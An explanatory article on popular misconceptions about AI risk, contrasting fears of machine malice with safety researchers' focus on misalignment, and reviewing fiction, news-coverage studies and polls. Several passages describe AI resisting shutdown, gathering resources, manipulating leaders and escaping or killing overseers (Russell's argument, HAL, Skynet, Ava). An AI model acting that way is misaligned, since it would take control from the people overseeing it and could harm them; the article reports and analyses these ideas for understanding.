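# Popular Misconceptions About AI Risk, and Why Safety Researchers Focus on Alignment Rather Than Malice

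## What is the common misconception, and what do safety researchers say instead?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will do serious harm, from fraud and faulty software to human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, which are known as existential risks. Films often depict the danger as a machine that becomes conscious, comes to hate its makers and attacks them. AI safety researchers generally consider that picture misleading. They worry mainly about misalignment, which occurs when an AI system departs from the goals or limits that its designers and users intend. They think a misaligned system could do great damage without any wish to hurt anyone.

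Safety organisations have been correcting this misconception for about two decades, often with lists of myths. Most of the reasons on those lists hold up well, but the short versions that people remember leave out dangers that the same organisations take seriously.

### Consciousness, evil and robots

*The Top Myths About Advanced AI* is one such list, from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. It starts with headlines like "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind" and the armed metal robot typically pictured beside them. The institute finds three separate mistakes there: concern with consciousness, with evil and with robots.

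Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it feels like to see a colour or hear a sound. The institute uses the example of a driverless car to explain why it sets consciousness aside. A pedestrian hit by the car suffers the same injury whether or not the car experiences anything. A machine also doesn't need experiences to have goals, at least in the narrow sense of behaving as if it were aiming at something. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in that sense, and its lack of experience makes it no less dangerous. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a paper on whether AI could be conscious, also separates intelligence from consciousness and defines intelligence by what a system can do.

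In a review of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that set off much of the public debate, the philosopher John Searle argued that a malicious machine is dangerous only if its malice is real, that real malice requires consciousness, and that computers are not conscious. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI, replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* with an example from finance. In 2012, defective code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trading decisions in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million. The example shows that software can do damage without malice, but it is weak evidence for any larger claim, since the code was not planning anything and threatened only one firm's money.

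The Future of Life Institute responds to the fear of evil machines by saying that "the real worry isn't malevolence, but competence". A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would by definition be very good at attaining its goals, so a great deal would depend on what those goals were. People who build a hydroelectric dam do not hate the ants whose nest they flood. MIRI offers a similar comparison with invasive species, which can drive their competitors extinct without any hostility towards them. These analogies illustrate what harm through indifference would look like, but expecting indifference from an AI system requires a separate argument about how its goals could go wrong.

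As for robots, the institute argues that a misaligned superintelligence would need only an internet connection. It could outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders, or pay people to do physical work for it without their knowing whom they served. Humans control tigers by being smarter, the institute adds, and not by being stronger. All of this assumes a very high level of ability, but the assumption concerns intelligence and has nothing to do with metal bodies. (The same page includes remarks on timing, from a period when most of the people worried about superhuman AI thought it decades away. Those remarks have aged. The points about consciousness, evil and robots do not depend on them.)

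### Where the correction came from

Much of the argument goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at MIRI. His early work *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out to analyse how an AI's psychology would differ from a human's, and counted both "uncaring" and "malevolent" behaviour among the possible outcomes. He made the argument more fully in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the Oxford University Press collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008; draft, 2006).

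Yudkowsky's chapter criticises anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human feelings, motives or thoughts to something that may not have them. He attributes the habit to evolution. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, so they could reliably predict it by imagining themselves in its place. People who use the same method on a machine imagine it with a human character. His example is Agent Smith in *The Matrix*, an artificial intelligence who begins as a blank-faced official and later shows disgust at humanity with a recognisably human grimace.

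He also draws on a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told participants stories about "Uncomp", a computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. Participants' answers to questions about the stories showed strong anthropomorphism, although less than in a parallel group who heard the same stories about God. People in the God group who said they believed God could be everywhere at once still retold the stories as if he were in one place, doing one thing at a time. The experiment supports the claim that people humanise such things without noticing, but it did not test whether they also imagine hatred.

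Yudkowsky was correcting optimists as much as pessimists. He gave the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" to the leap from what a powerful AI could do to what it would do. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that it would. His examples of the fallacy include the argument that we should not build AI because it could wipe out humanity, and the argument that we should build it because it could save millions of lives. Both arguments leave out the AI's motives. For the same reason, he dismissed predictions of both "marching robot armies" and a cure for cancer, and said that the real task was to build one particular system whose makers could justifiably say in advance that its effects would be good. The chapter's most famous line, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you but can use your atoms for something else, is part of this argument about motive.

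The correction reached a wider audience in November 2014 through an exchange on Edge.org, a website where scientists debate one another. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that stories of AI doom project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Being smart, he wrote, is not the same as wanting something. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) agreed that it would be anthropomorphism to expect megalomaniac machines, but argued that taking over the world would be useful for almost any goal a superhuman AI might have, even calculating the digits of pi. Yudkowsky had warned his readers against generalising over all possible minds, so MIRI's claim is bolder than his and needs its own defence.

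Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, joined the same exchange. In the passage that MIRI quotes in its reply to Searle, Russell dismissed "spooky emergent consciousness" and named as the primary concern "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he meant how well a decision's expected results score on a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes presumably supplied by a human designer. The ranking may not match human values, and a sufficiently capable system will tend to protect itself and gather resources to complete its task. Russell knew Yudkowsky's work. His textbook, written with Peter Norvig, discusses the 2008 chapter and its advice to design friendliness in from the start, in a passage quoted in the reference article *Friendly artificial intelligence*.

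The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the most quotable version while answering questions on Reddit in October 2015. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, republished his answers for the Future of Life Institute. A teacher of AI had described "The Terminator Conversation", in which he told his classes that the media exaggerated the danger and that the real problem was unpredictable behaviour in unusual cases, as with any complex, poorly understood code. Hawking agreed about the media and added, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He then gave the example of the dam and the anthill. The two agreed less than it sounds, because the teacher was worried about software that behaves erratically, while Hawking was worried about software that does the wrong job extremely well.

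Press coverage blurred the distinction. The Independent's story *Stephen Hawking: Artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity* quoted the sentence correctly but described it as a warning that computers might "kill us by accident".

These statements express a shared position and should not count as several independent confirmations of it. Hawking sat on the institute's scientific advisory board, and he, Russell and Max Tegmark had already written an article together on superintelligent machines.

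### Two meanings of malice

Hawking's sentence refers to AI malice, which means an AI system wanting to hurt people as an end in itself, as a film villain does. The correction does not apply to malicious use, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm. Malicious use becomes more dangerous as systems become more competent, and alignment may not help much, because a system that did exactly what its user intended would also help a user who intended a massacre. Searle, who thought that machines could not have motives, found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. The Future of Life Institute lists the development of lethal autonomous weapons among the questions that deserve serious debate once the myths are dispelled.

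The computer scientist Jaron Lanier opened the Edge exchange with *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), which asked readers to imagine a small assassination drone that anyone could print cheaply at home. He compared teenagers or terrorists releasing swarms of these drones with a computer program doing so on its own, and thought the difference hardly mattered. In his view, the drone is the problem in both cases, and talk of AI distracts society from the politically awkward work of controlling such devices. MIRI replied that this was like crediting human dominance of the planet to our bodies instead of our intelligence. Lanier is right about a weapon that already exists and is equally deadly whoever uses it, but his argument is weaker when the intelligence supplies the means of harm, for instance by inventing the weapon or persuading someone to use it.

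### Four sources of harm

Even with both kinds of malice on the table, some harms remain unaccounted for. It helps to distinguish four sources.

| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone deliberately uses AI to do harm | A fraudster imitates a grandson's voice to get money from his grandmother |
| Accident | A system malfunctions, or people make a mistake in building or running it | A car's automatic braking fails to detect a lorry in low sun |
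| Misalignment | A system works well, but towards something its designers or users did not intend | A video app built to maximise viewing time keeps people up with clips they regret watching |
| Social pressures | Competition or other incentives push people into choices that are collectively harmful | Two companies each release a chatbot half-tested because each fears the other will be first |

In the video example, viewing time is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people really want, which is satisfied viewers.

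These categories overlap. Knight Capital's loss was an accident because its code was defective, yet MIRI used it to illustrate misalignment because the algorithms were efficient at something their programmers had not intended. A rough way to distinguish accidents from misalignment is to ask what would happen if the system became more capable. A better braking system has fewer accidents, while a video app that is better at maximising viewing time does more of the wrong thing. Yudkowsky also divided failed attempts to build a friendly AI into technical failures, where the code does not work as its makers believe, and philosophical failures, where it works as planned but they have chosen the wrong thing to build.

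Social pressures are the hardest source of risk to picture because they can cause harm even when no machine is faulty and no one is malicious. Lanier gives the example of translation software, which works as intended but needs new examples from human translators every day. Companies collect these examples without paying for them, while the translators' earnings fall. The sources of risk can also combine, as when a company rushes to release a misaligned system and a criminal then discovers that it will carry out harmful requests.

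### How developers build present-day systems

Russell wrote of a machine whose goal a designer specifies. Developers make today's leading systems differently, and several disputes about these systems depend on the details. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run very large amounts of text through a network of billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts those numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of writing, including a story about a murderous computer. In post-training, developers turn this model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and then reinforcing responses that score well with human raters, with other models or on automatic checks such as whether a piece of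 code runs. Developers choose the examples and the scoring, but they do not write the system's goals into it line by line, and they have to test it to find out how it behaves. An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The model chooses a step, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. An agent can therefore move money or delete files without a body.

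### Who counts as an expert

Claims that "experts" do or do not fear misalignment often conflate groups with different training and concerns. AI safety researchers are a small part of the field. Some of them work on what Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call AI existential safety, the effort to keep AI from posing risks on the scale of human extinction. AI researchers in the broad sense are everyone who does research on or with AI, and most do not work on safety. MIRI observed in its reply to Searle that people in the field generally use "AI" to mean techniques such as speech recognition, and that most had heard the arguments about superintelligence only secondhand. A third group, scholars of AI's social effects, includes lawyers, economists and sociologists who study matters such as discrimination, surveillance and work. Lanier is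 a computer scientist, but his complaint about the translators is close to their concerns.

The Future of Life Institute switches between these groups within a few paragraphs. It says that "AI researchers" do not worry about a robot uprising, then presents misalignment as the main concern of "the beneficial-AI movement", a much smaller group. The best-known people in the debate do not fit neatly into any one group either. Hawking was a physicist, Pinker is a psychologist and Searle was a philosopher, while Russell is both an AI researcher and a safety researcher. Many safety researchers think misalignment is the main danger, but that view does not represent AI researchers as a whole, many of whom worry more about malicious people.

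## What do films, fiction and the news actually show?

Fiction and the news portray AI risk differently, although people who try to correct the popular picture of it tend to blame films and newspapers together. Fiction relies heavily on human-like machines that escape human control, though some of the most famous ones have more understandable reasons for killing than their reputation suggests. News coverage, at least in the years that researchers have measured, is mostly about issues such as jobs, deception and privacy, and only a small share of it mentions the end of humanity.

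### Machines in fiction

The broadest overview of the fiction is *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, produced with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. It draws on four workshops in 2017 and 2018, where more than 150 people, including literary scholars, AI scientists, journalists and policymakers, discussed how stories portray intelligent machines. It covers the English-speaking West, particularly the UK. The organisers present it as a write-up of those discussions, not a systematic review, so its generalisations rest mainly on expert judgement, and it gives few figures to support them.

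The stories go back to ancient Greece. In the *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus has faithful golden attendants with minds and voices. In legend, he also built Talos, a bronze giant that patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at invaders. The review describes Talos as "the first killer robot", but Talos was doing the job Hephaestus built it for, so in this report's terms it is a weapon and not a rebel. The rebellion plot is more recent. In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", the robots rise up and destroy their masters. The review treats the *Terminator* films and the television series *Westworld* as retellings of that story.

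Fictional AI usually has a human-like body, and the review gives three explanations. People in the West generally think of humans as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligences, including gods and angels, in human form. Storytellers often give machines human work, as with C-3PO in *Star Wars*, who is a translator and diplomat. Film and television also need bodies on screen, and having an actor play the machine is the easiest way to include it in a human drama. None of these explanations is evidence of how dangerous a real system would be. A smaller number of stories feature machines without bodies. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, people depend on and worship a vast distributed system until it fails, and in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, the Minds govern whole societies benevolently.

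The review's second finding is that Western portrayals of AI go to extremes of both hope and fear. Its example of extreme hope is a 2014 newspaper article in which Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek put the eradication of war, disease and poverty high on the list of what AI might achieve. Most accounts of the debate describe these same scientists as people who warned about AI. The fears listed in the review are that machines will make people obsolete, alienate them from one another, take away their humanity, or enslave or destroy them.

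According to the workshop participants, whether people feel hope or fear about AI depends largely on whether they feel in control of it. This is one of the few points on which the review has data. A researcher at the first workshop presented an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, recurs in films about AI. Loss of control is a broader idea than malice, since a film about a captain losing control of a ship could involve either a mutiny or a broken rudder.

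Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, developed the point about control into a scheme. They surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a fear as its counterpart:

| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
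| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn against us |

Only one of the four fears, uprising, involves machines that attack people. It is paired with one group's hope of using AI to dominate others, which those others would fear as malicious use. The scheme suggests that fiction about AI has more than one theme, but it does not measure how often each theme appears, so it cannot be used to determine whether uprising takes up a quarter of the stories or most of them.

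The preference for hostile robots in fiction may also be regional. The Royal Society's review notes that intelligent machines are most often portrayed in the UK by the T-800, the muscular killer of the *Terminator* films, and in Japan by Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat who is everybody's friend. Japanese stories also tend to give machines bodies, but more often present them as friends or tools. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, was the friendly hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968. Tetsujin-28, a giant robot from a popular 1956 comic, has no will of its own, and a person steers it by remote control.

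Commentators like this contrast and often state it more firmly than the evidence allows. The press notice for the Royal Society's review *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) presents it as a central question, but the review itself puts it in a box of suggestions for future research, because the first phase of the project covered only Western stories in English. A few well-chosen friendly robot characters do not show that a culture rarely imagines hostile ones.

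### HAL, Skynet and Ava

Fictional machines turn on their makers for many reasons, and AI malice in the strict sense is only one of them. Three well-known films show the range.

HAL 9000 is the computer that runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). After HAL reports a fault in a part that turns out to work, the two astronauts who are awake discuss disconnecting the computer. HAL learns of the plan by reading their lips. It then kills one of them, switches off the life support of three colleagues in hibernation, and refuses to let the last astronaut back on board, saying the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Once he has disconnected HAL, a recorded briefing reveals that mission control had told only the computer the true purpose of the voyage.

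The film leaves HAL's reasons partly open, and a viewer could attribute the killings to a malfunction or to fear of being switched off. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name and the sequel *2010* (1984) explain that HAL was designed to process information accurately and without concealment, but officials then ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew. It could not obey both instructions while the crew were alive and asking questions. On this account, HAL felt no hatred for the astronauts and found a way to continue the mission that nobody intended, which is much closer to misalignment than to malice.

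Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, fits the stereotype better. It becomes self-aware and tries to exterminate humanity, but the first two films give it a motive other than cruelty. A soldier in *The Terminator* (1984) explains that Skynet came to see all people as a threat, and *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that its operators had panicked and tried to shut it down. Its robots have no feelings about their victims. In the second film, the human resistance captures a robot of the same model as the killer in the first, gives it new instructions and sends it to protect a child, which it does with equal determination. This illustrates a point safety researchers often make, that the danger of such a machine depends on its goal.

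In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), the robot Ava wants to escape from the inventor who built her and keeps her prisoner. She wins the sympathy of a young programmer who has come to test whether she can pass for a mind like ours, uses him to escape, helps kill the inventor, and leaves the programmer locked inside the building. The film never makes clear whether she feels anything for the programmer, and the ending is chilling largely because she may not.

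These three films were chosen for their fame, so they don't show how common each motive is. Fiction also has malicious machines, such as Agent Smith in *The Matrix*, Yudkowsky's example of a humanised AI. But in each of the three films, the violence follows an attempt to switch the machine off or a decision to keep it captive. Russell expects that any sufficiently capable system with a task to finish will tend to resist being switched off. The films differ from the researchers' concerns mainly in giving the machines consciousness and human faces. Viewers tend to remember the metal skull with red eyes, which is cruder than the plots.

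### How often the news mentions extinction

The complaint that the press is full of killer robots could mean that journalists often write about AI destroying humanity, describe machines as having minds of their own, or illustrate articles with pictures of robots. Researchers have measured the first two fairly well but have hardly studied the third.

The largest relevant count is by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched a database of online news for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "deepfake" and "autonomous weapon". They kept only articles from national news outlets with a rating for political bias. They downloaded 42,853 articles from 27 countries, but paywalls and dead links prevented them from getting nearly three-quarters of the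 articles they wanted.

They then gave the articles to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which picked out those that described an effect of an AI system and summarised each negative effect in one sentence. This produced 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 1,060 harms into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest into the same categories. An article counted towards every category in which it mentioned at least one harm, so the shares overlap.

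| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, political manipulation, damage to journalism |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, discrimination, breach of copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health, loss of human creativity |
| Content safety | 8.29% | Child abuse material, hate speech, non-consensual sexual images |
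| Existential | 7.24% | Extinction, collapse of civilisation, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.86% | Use of energy and water, carbon emissions |

The model found a harm from AI in 16,312 of the 42,853 articles, and about one in fourteen of those 16,312 mentioned an existential harm. That is about 2.8% of all the articles. Existential risk made up 3.5% of the individual harms.

The proportions vary somewhat by region and political leaning. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of articles from Europe, 9.0% from the Middle East and 6.7% from North America. Africa had the lowest share. Outlets on the political right mentioned it in 9.1% of their articles, and those on the left in 6.8%. In every region, it appeared far less often than the societal or legal categories.

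The language model's coding agreed only modestly with that of human coders, averaging 0.60 across all categories on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported results only for the six categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases that people had found. One of the categories they dropped was system and operational risk, which includes malfunctions and security flaws and accounted for 14% of all the harms, so the table understates how much the press writes about AI that malfunctions.

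The model handled existential risk well compared with some other categories. It found 95% of the examples that the human coders had labelled existential, and 75% of its existential labels were correct. Because it applied the label too often, the true share is probably a little lower than 7.24%, although the test included only 38 existential examples. In the model's instructions, as printed in the paper's appendix, the label for existential threats is paired with a definition about unequal access to AI, apparently through a copying error. The test results suggest that the model followed the label rather than the definition.

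Other limits matter more here. The sample is in English, contains nothing from Latin America, draws 43% of its articles from the United States, and leaves out newspapers that charge for access. A passing mention in the last paragraph counts as much as a front-page story. The existential category covers every route to catastrophe, including AI systems that "counter human interests", loss of control and nuclear war. The results therefore don't show how many of these articles described a machine that hates people and how many described the indifferent system that safety researchers worry about.

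### Malicious people in the news

A second paper by the same team offers a partial answer. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 12,385 articles from six countries, drawn from the same news database and period. It uses a different set of categories, taken from a repository of AI risks that MIT researchers compiled from 56 earlier lists. The model's coding was much better this time, with an average score of 0.90. The new categories have the advantage of separating harm by "malicious actors" from failures of AI systems themselves.

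The press wrote considerably more about people misusing AI than about AI going wrong by itself. Malicious actors and misuse appeared in between 31.1% of articles (in the United States) and 38.6% (in Australia), and were the most common category in four of the six countries (Australia, the UK, India and Israel). Failures and limitations of AI systems, which include both dangerous capabilities and ordinary unreliability, appeared in 21.4% of articles in Israel, 20.0% in the United States and a smaller share elsewhere.

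The "malicious actors" category mostly covers disinformation, cyberattacks and targeted manipulation rather than terrorism. In the American part of the sample, it also included many political grievances. Right-wing outlets complained of a government effort to "make AI woke", and left-wing outlets complained that AI could push a far-right agenda on social media. Allaham and colleagues found very few articles in the left-wing outlets about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons, the kind of misuse that most worries safety researchers.

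The category of system failures is just as mixed. In left-wing American outlets, it covered complaints that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has no moral compass and relies on crude safeguards that people can easily break. Right-wing outlets gave more attention to the possibility of AI annihilating humankind. We therefore can't assume that the fifth of articles on "safety" were all about doom. The two papers also share authors, a source of articles and a coding model, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

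### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

Human coders have reached similar conclusions with smaller samples. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles mainly about AI, published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article for the costs and benefits it mentioned.

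The most common complaint, in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Concerns about power and regulation followed at 27%, and bias and inequality at 25%. About 10% of articles linked AI to crime, war or security problems, and 9% raised unforeseen risks or a technology running out of control. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five of the 208 articles mentioned mass unemployment. Terms such as "superintelligence" were rare, and the articles that used them tended to criticise them. Nine in ten articles dealt mainly with the present.

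The three newspapers differed considerably. Half of the *Post*'s articles presented costs as outweighing benefits, while 58% of the *Journal*'s presented benefits as outweighing costs. The *Post* also had more of the apocalyptic passages, including a columnist's suggestion that humanity may have "spawned something we cannot govern". But Vicsek and colleagues describe such passages as a very minor part of even the *Post*'s coverage.

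*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined 1,588 articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of the US, the UK, Germany and Switzerland. The tabloids, where stories about killer robots might seem more likely, included *The Sun*, *Bild* and the *New York Post*. Trained coders recorded how the articles framed AI, meaning which aspects they chose to stress. Practical progress was the most common frame, at 35.5% of all the frames found, followed by scientific and technical uncertainty at 16%. Ethics was the rarest. A single category covered visions of AI as either a saviour or a destroyer, and within it the hopeful versions were generally more common among the people journalists quoted.

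Zai and colleagues also ran an automated analysis of the same articles. It matched the human coders on the main topics but often misclassified the attitude. The coders found mostly favourable accounts of progress, while the automated analysis found mostly unfavourable ones. Its statistical technique, which is older than GPT-4o, detects clusters of words but misses much of their context. Even so, the result is a reason to trust automated counts of topics more than automated judgements of tone.

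Both of these hand-coded studies stop before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. This is a serious gap, because coverage of AI in the three American dailies surged in 2023 and public warnings about extinction became much more prominent. The University of Manchester's summary of *Less hype, more drama*, by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, gives some idea of what changed. They read coverage in *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. Comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three. Their larger finding was that journalists presented AI as inevitable but its effects as undecided, with governments, companies, experts and citizens fighting over them.

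This is compatible with the 7.24%, because a theme can recur in every newspaper and still appear in a small minority of articles, particularly when the total number of articles is growing fast. To take invented figures, a newspaper that ran three articles on AI and extinction in 2021 and thirty in 2023 would seem to its readers to have become obsessed with the subject, even if the share of articles had not changed. The fear was not new to journalism. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites a study by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of thirty years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside growing hope for benefits such as better healthcare.

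None of these samples extends beyond 2024. Anthis and colleagues published their analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts in 2026, but the material dates from 2018 to 2024. The figures in this section therefore describe press coverage in the early 2020s, not in 2026.

### Minds and feelings in news reports

A newspaper can encourage the idea of a malicious machine without mentioning extinction, by writing about software as though it had thoughts and intentions. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) looked for this kind of language in 18,032 articles published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East.

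The researchers first selected 1,631 articles that were mainly about language models. A program that analyses grammar then found 2,188 sentences with a language model as the subject. Coders sorted these by hand into sentences that present the model as doing something, such as writing or answering, and sentences that also credit it with mental activity, such as thinking or understanding.

The first kind was common, with 45.5% of the articles about language models presenting the technology as an agent. The second was much rarer, at 8.8% of those articles, or 0.8% of the whole collection. Nguyen and Wischnewski found no sentences that attributed feelings or experiences to a language model. Because hatred is a feeling, this is the most direct evidence available on the question of malice.

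The method covers only sentences about existing language models, so it can miss alarming articles, which are more likely to have "a superintelligence" or "the robots" as their subject. Journalists seldom challenged the idea of machine agency, and only about 6% of the sentences contained a denial, such as a statement that the model does not understand. Some writers used human-like language to attack the companies' claims, for instance by calling chatbots "bullshitters". How often human-like language appeared varied by outlet but not by region of the world.

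The people who build AI disagree about how to describe it. Anthis and colleagues interviewed 57 AI professionals and analyzed newspapers and Twitter, and they describe an ongoing dispute between those who regard AI as a passive tool and those who see something like a "digital mind". A journalist who writes that a model "decided" something may be repeating the way engineers ordinarily talk.

### Pictures of robots

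The complaint about the press is most plausible for pictures, though the evidence there is also the thinnest. According to the Royal Society's review, the Terminator is "the image of choice" for many British print and online outlets when they discuss AI safety. The review adds that stock images of AI tend to show a white plastic man with visibly Caucasian features. A similar image, of an armed metal robot, appears at the top of the Future of Life Institute's list of myths.

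The review gives no counts for either claim. Its participants included journalists and communicators who knew the trade well, so their impression deserves some weight, but we can't tell from it whether robots accompany one AI story in five or one in fifty. The review called for studies of how often such images recur.

The content analyses do not fill the gap, because they cover only text. Allaham and colleagues downloaded the titles and text of articles, and the German-Swiss-British-American study and the one on language models both drew on text archives. An article on copyright law illustrated with a picture of an android would count in all of these studies only as an article on copyright law. It is therefore quite possible that the counts are right and that readers still remember many robots, especially readers who see only the headline and the picture as they scroll past.

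### Where fiction and news diverge

Fiction and news differ most in who does the harm. In the rebellion stories it is the machine, while in the news the machine is more often a tool used by a fraudster, a propagandist, an employer or a technology company. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* criticizes coverage in *The New York Times* for revolving around the industry's companies and their continuing storylines. That is a real fault, but it hardly shows that science fiction drives the coverage. The films are also set in an imagined future, whereas most of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues read were about products already in use.

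Some scholars would draw the line less sharply. In a review of research on AI journalism, Sanguinetti describes coverage as speculative and focused on economics, with more critical views appearing as the technology advanced. But speculation in business coverage is usually about markets and productivity, and it need not involve hostile machines.

No study cited here counts misalignment separately in news coverage. Some articles about it would be counted under existential risk, and others, such as a report on a video app that keeps teenagers awake, would probably be counted under mental health. Films tell the story of misalignment from beginning to end, though the machine is usually conscious. *2001* gives a clearer account than the average newspaper article about AI of a capable system that follows its orders to a result nobody wanted.

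## What does the public fear, and do stories of doom change it?

Polls only partly support the assumption behind lists of AI myths, which is that many people believe the myths. Most Americans now tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and some bring up *The Terminator* unprompted. But when people describe their worries in their own words, they talk more about lost skills and unreliable information. More of them also fear what other people will do with AI than what AI will do by itself. Pollsters have rarely asked whether a dangerous machine would be malicious, so there is little direct evidence about the belief that the lists are meant to correct.

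### British opinion before ChatGPT

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and weighted the answers to represent the national population. They asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, and the paper's title is one of the replies. Of the 622 people who answered, 42% described computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions, which is a reasonable definition. A quarter mentioned robots. About 8% volunteered some anxiety, and 36 answers were little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy".

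Only 14 people mentioned fiction, fewer than the title suggests. They most often named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy who wants his mother's love, perhaps because its title was so close to the wording of the question. *The Terminator* was mentioned twice.

The survey then presented eight statements, based on the hopes and fears in Cave and Dihal's scheme. These are the results for the four fears:

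| Fear | What the statement described | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | Over-reliance on machines, which replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Uprising | Computers becoming more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Alienation | People preferring AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | Enhanced bodies making us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

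The full wording of the uprising statement was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which is milder than its label because it includes no attack or ill will. The 45% who were concerned could have been thinking of anything from killer robots to dependence on software. The obsolescence statement was also ambiguous because it combined jobs with relationships and socialising, which Cave and colleagues acknowledge was an oversight.

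Twice as many respondents were also concerned (34%) as excited (17%) about one of the supposed hopes, that AI would strengthen the military with smarter weapons. This worry is about AI as a tool that people control.

### What people bring up themselves

Open questions are a better way to learn what people already worry about, because asking about extinction puts the idea in their minds. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people to name the main risks of AI to society in their own words. The most common answer, given by 27% of those concerned about the risks, was that AI would erode human abilities and social connections. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the answers with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025. She was struck by a schoolteacher who feared that children would leave the difficult parts of thinking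 to AI and never go through the struggle of learning.

Loss of control came next, but this category also included the complaint that society will be too slow to regulate AI, which is a criticism of governments.

Yam said that a "notable share" of the answers mentioned the films *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though she gave no figure. She thinks culture has primed people to fear AI in a way it did not with earlier inventions, and she could not remember any film about a sinister smartphone. Her account is good evidence that people have these fictional machines in mind, but weaker evidence of what they learned from them, particularly from *2001*, whose computer kills because of conflicting orders.

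People who call AI unsafe may mean that it gets facts wrong. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe, and the main reason they gave was that it produces inaccurate information. A safety researcher who read only the first figure might wrongly take it as support for worries about misalignment.

Jobs are the other everyday worry. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a Minnesota truck driver whose main fear is an endless line of self-driving lorries on the interstate where he works. In June 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier (TechSpot, *Pew survey*, 2026). Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years. These were direct questions about jobs, so the answers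 show how widespread the expectation is, but not that it is people's main worry about AI.

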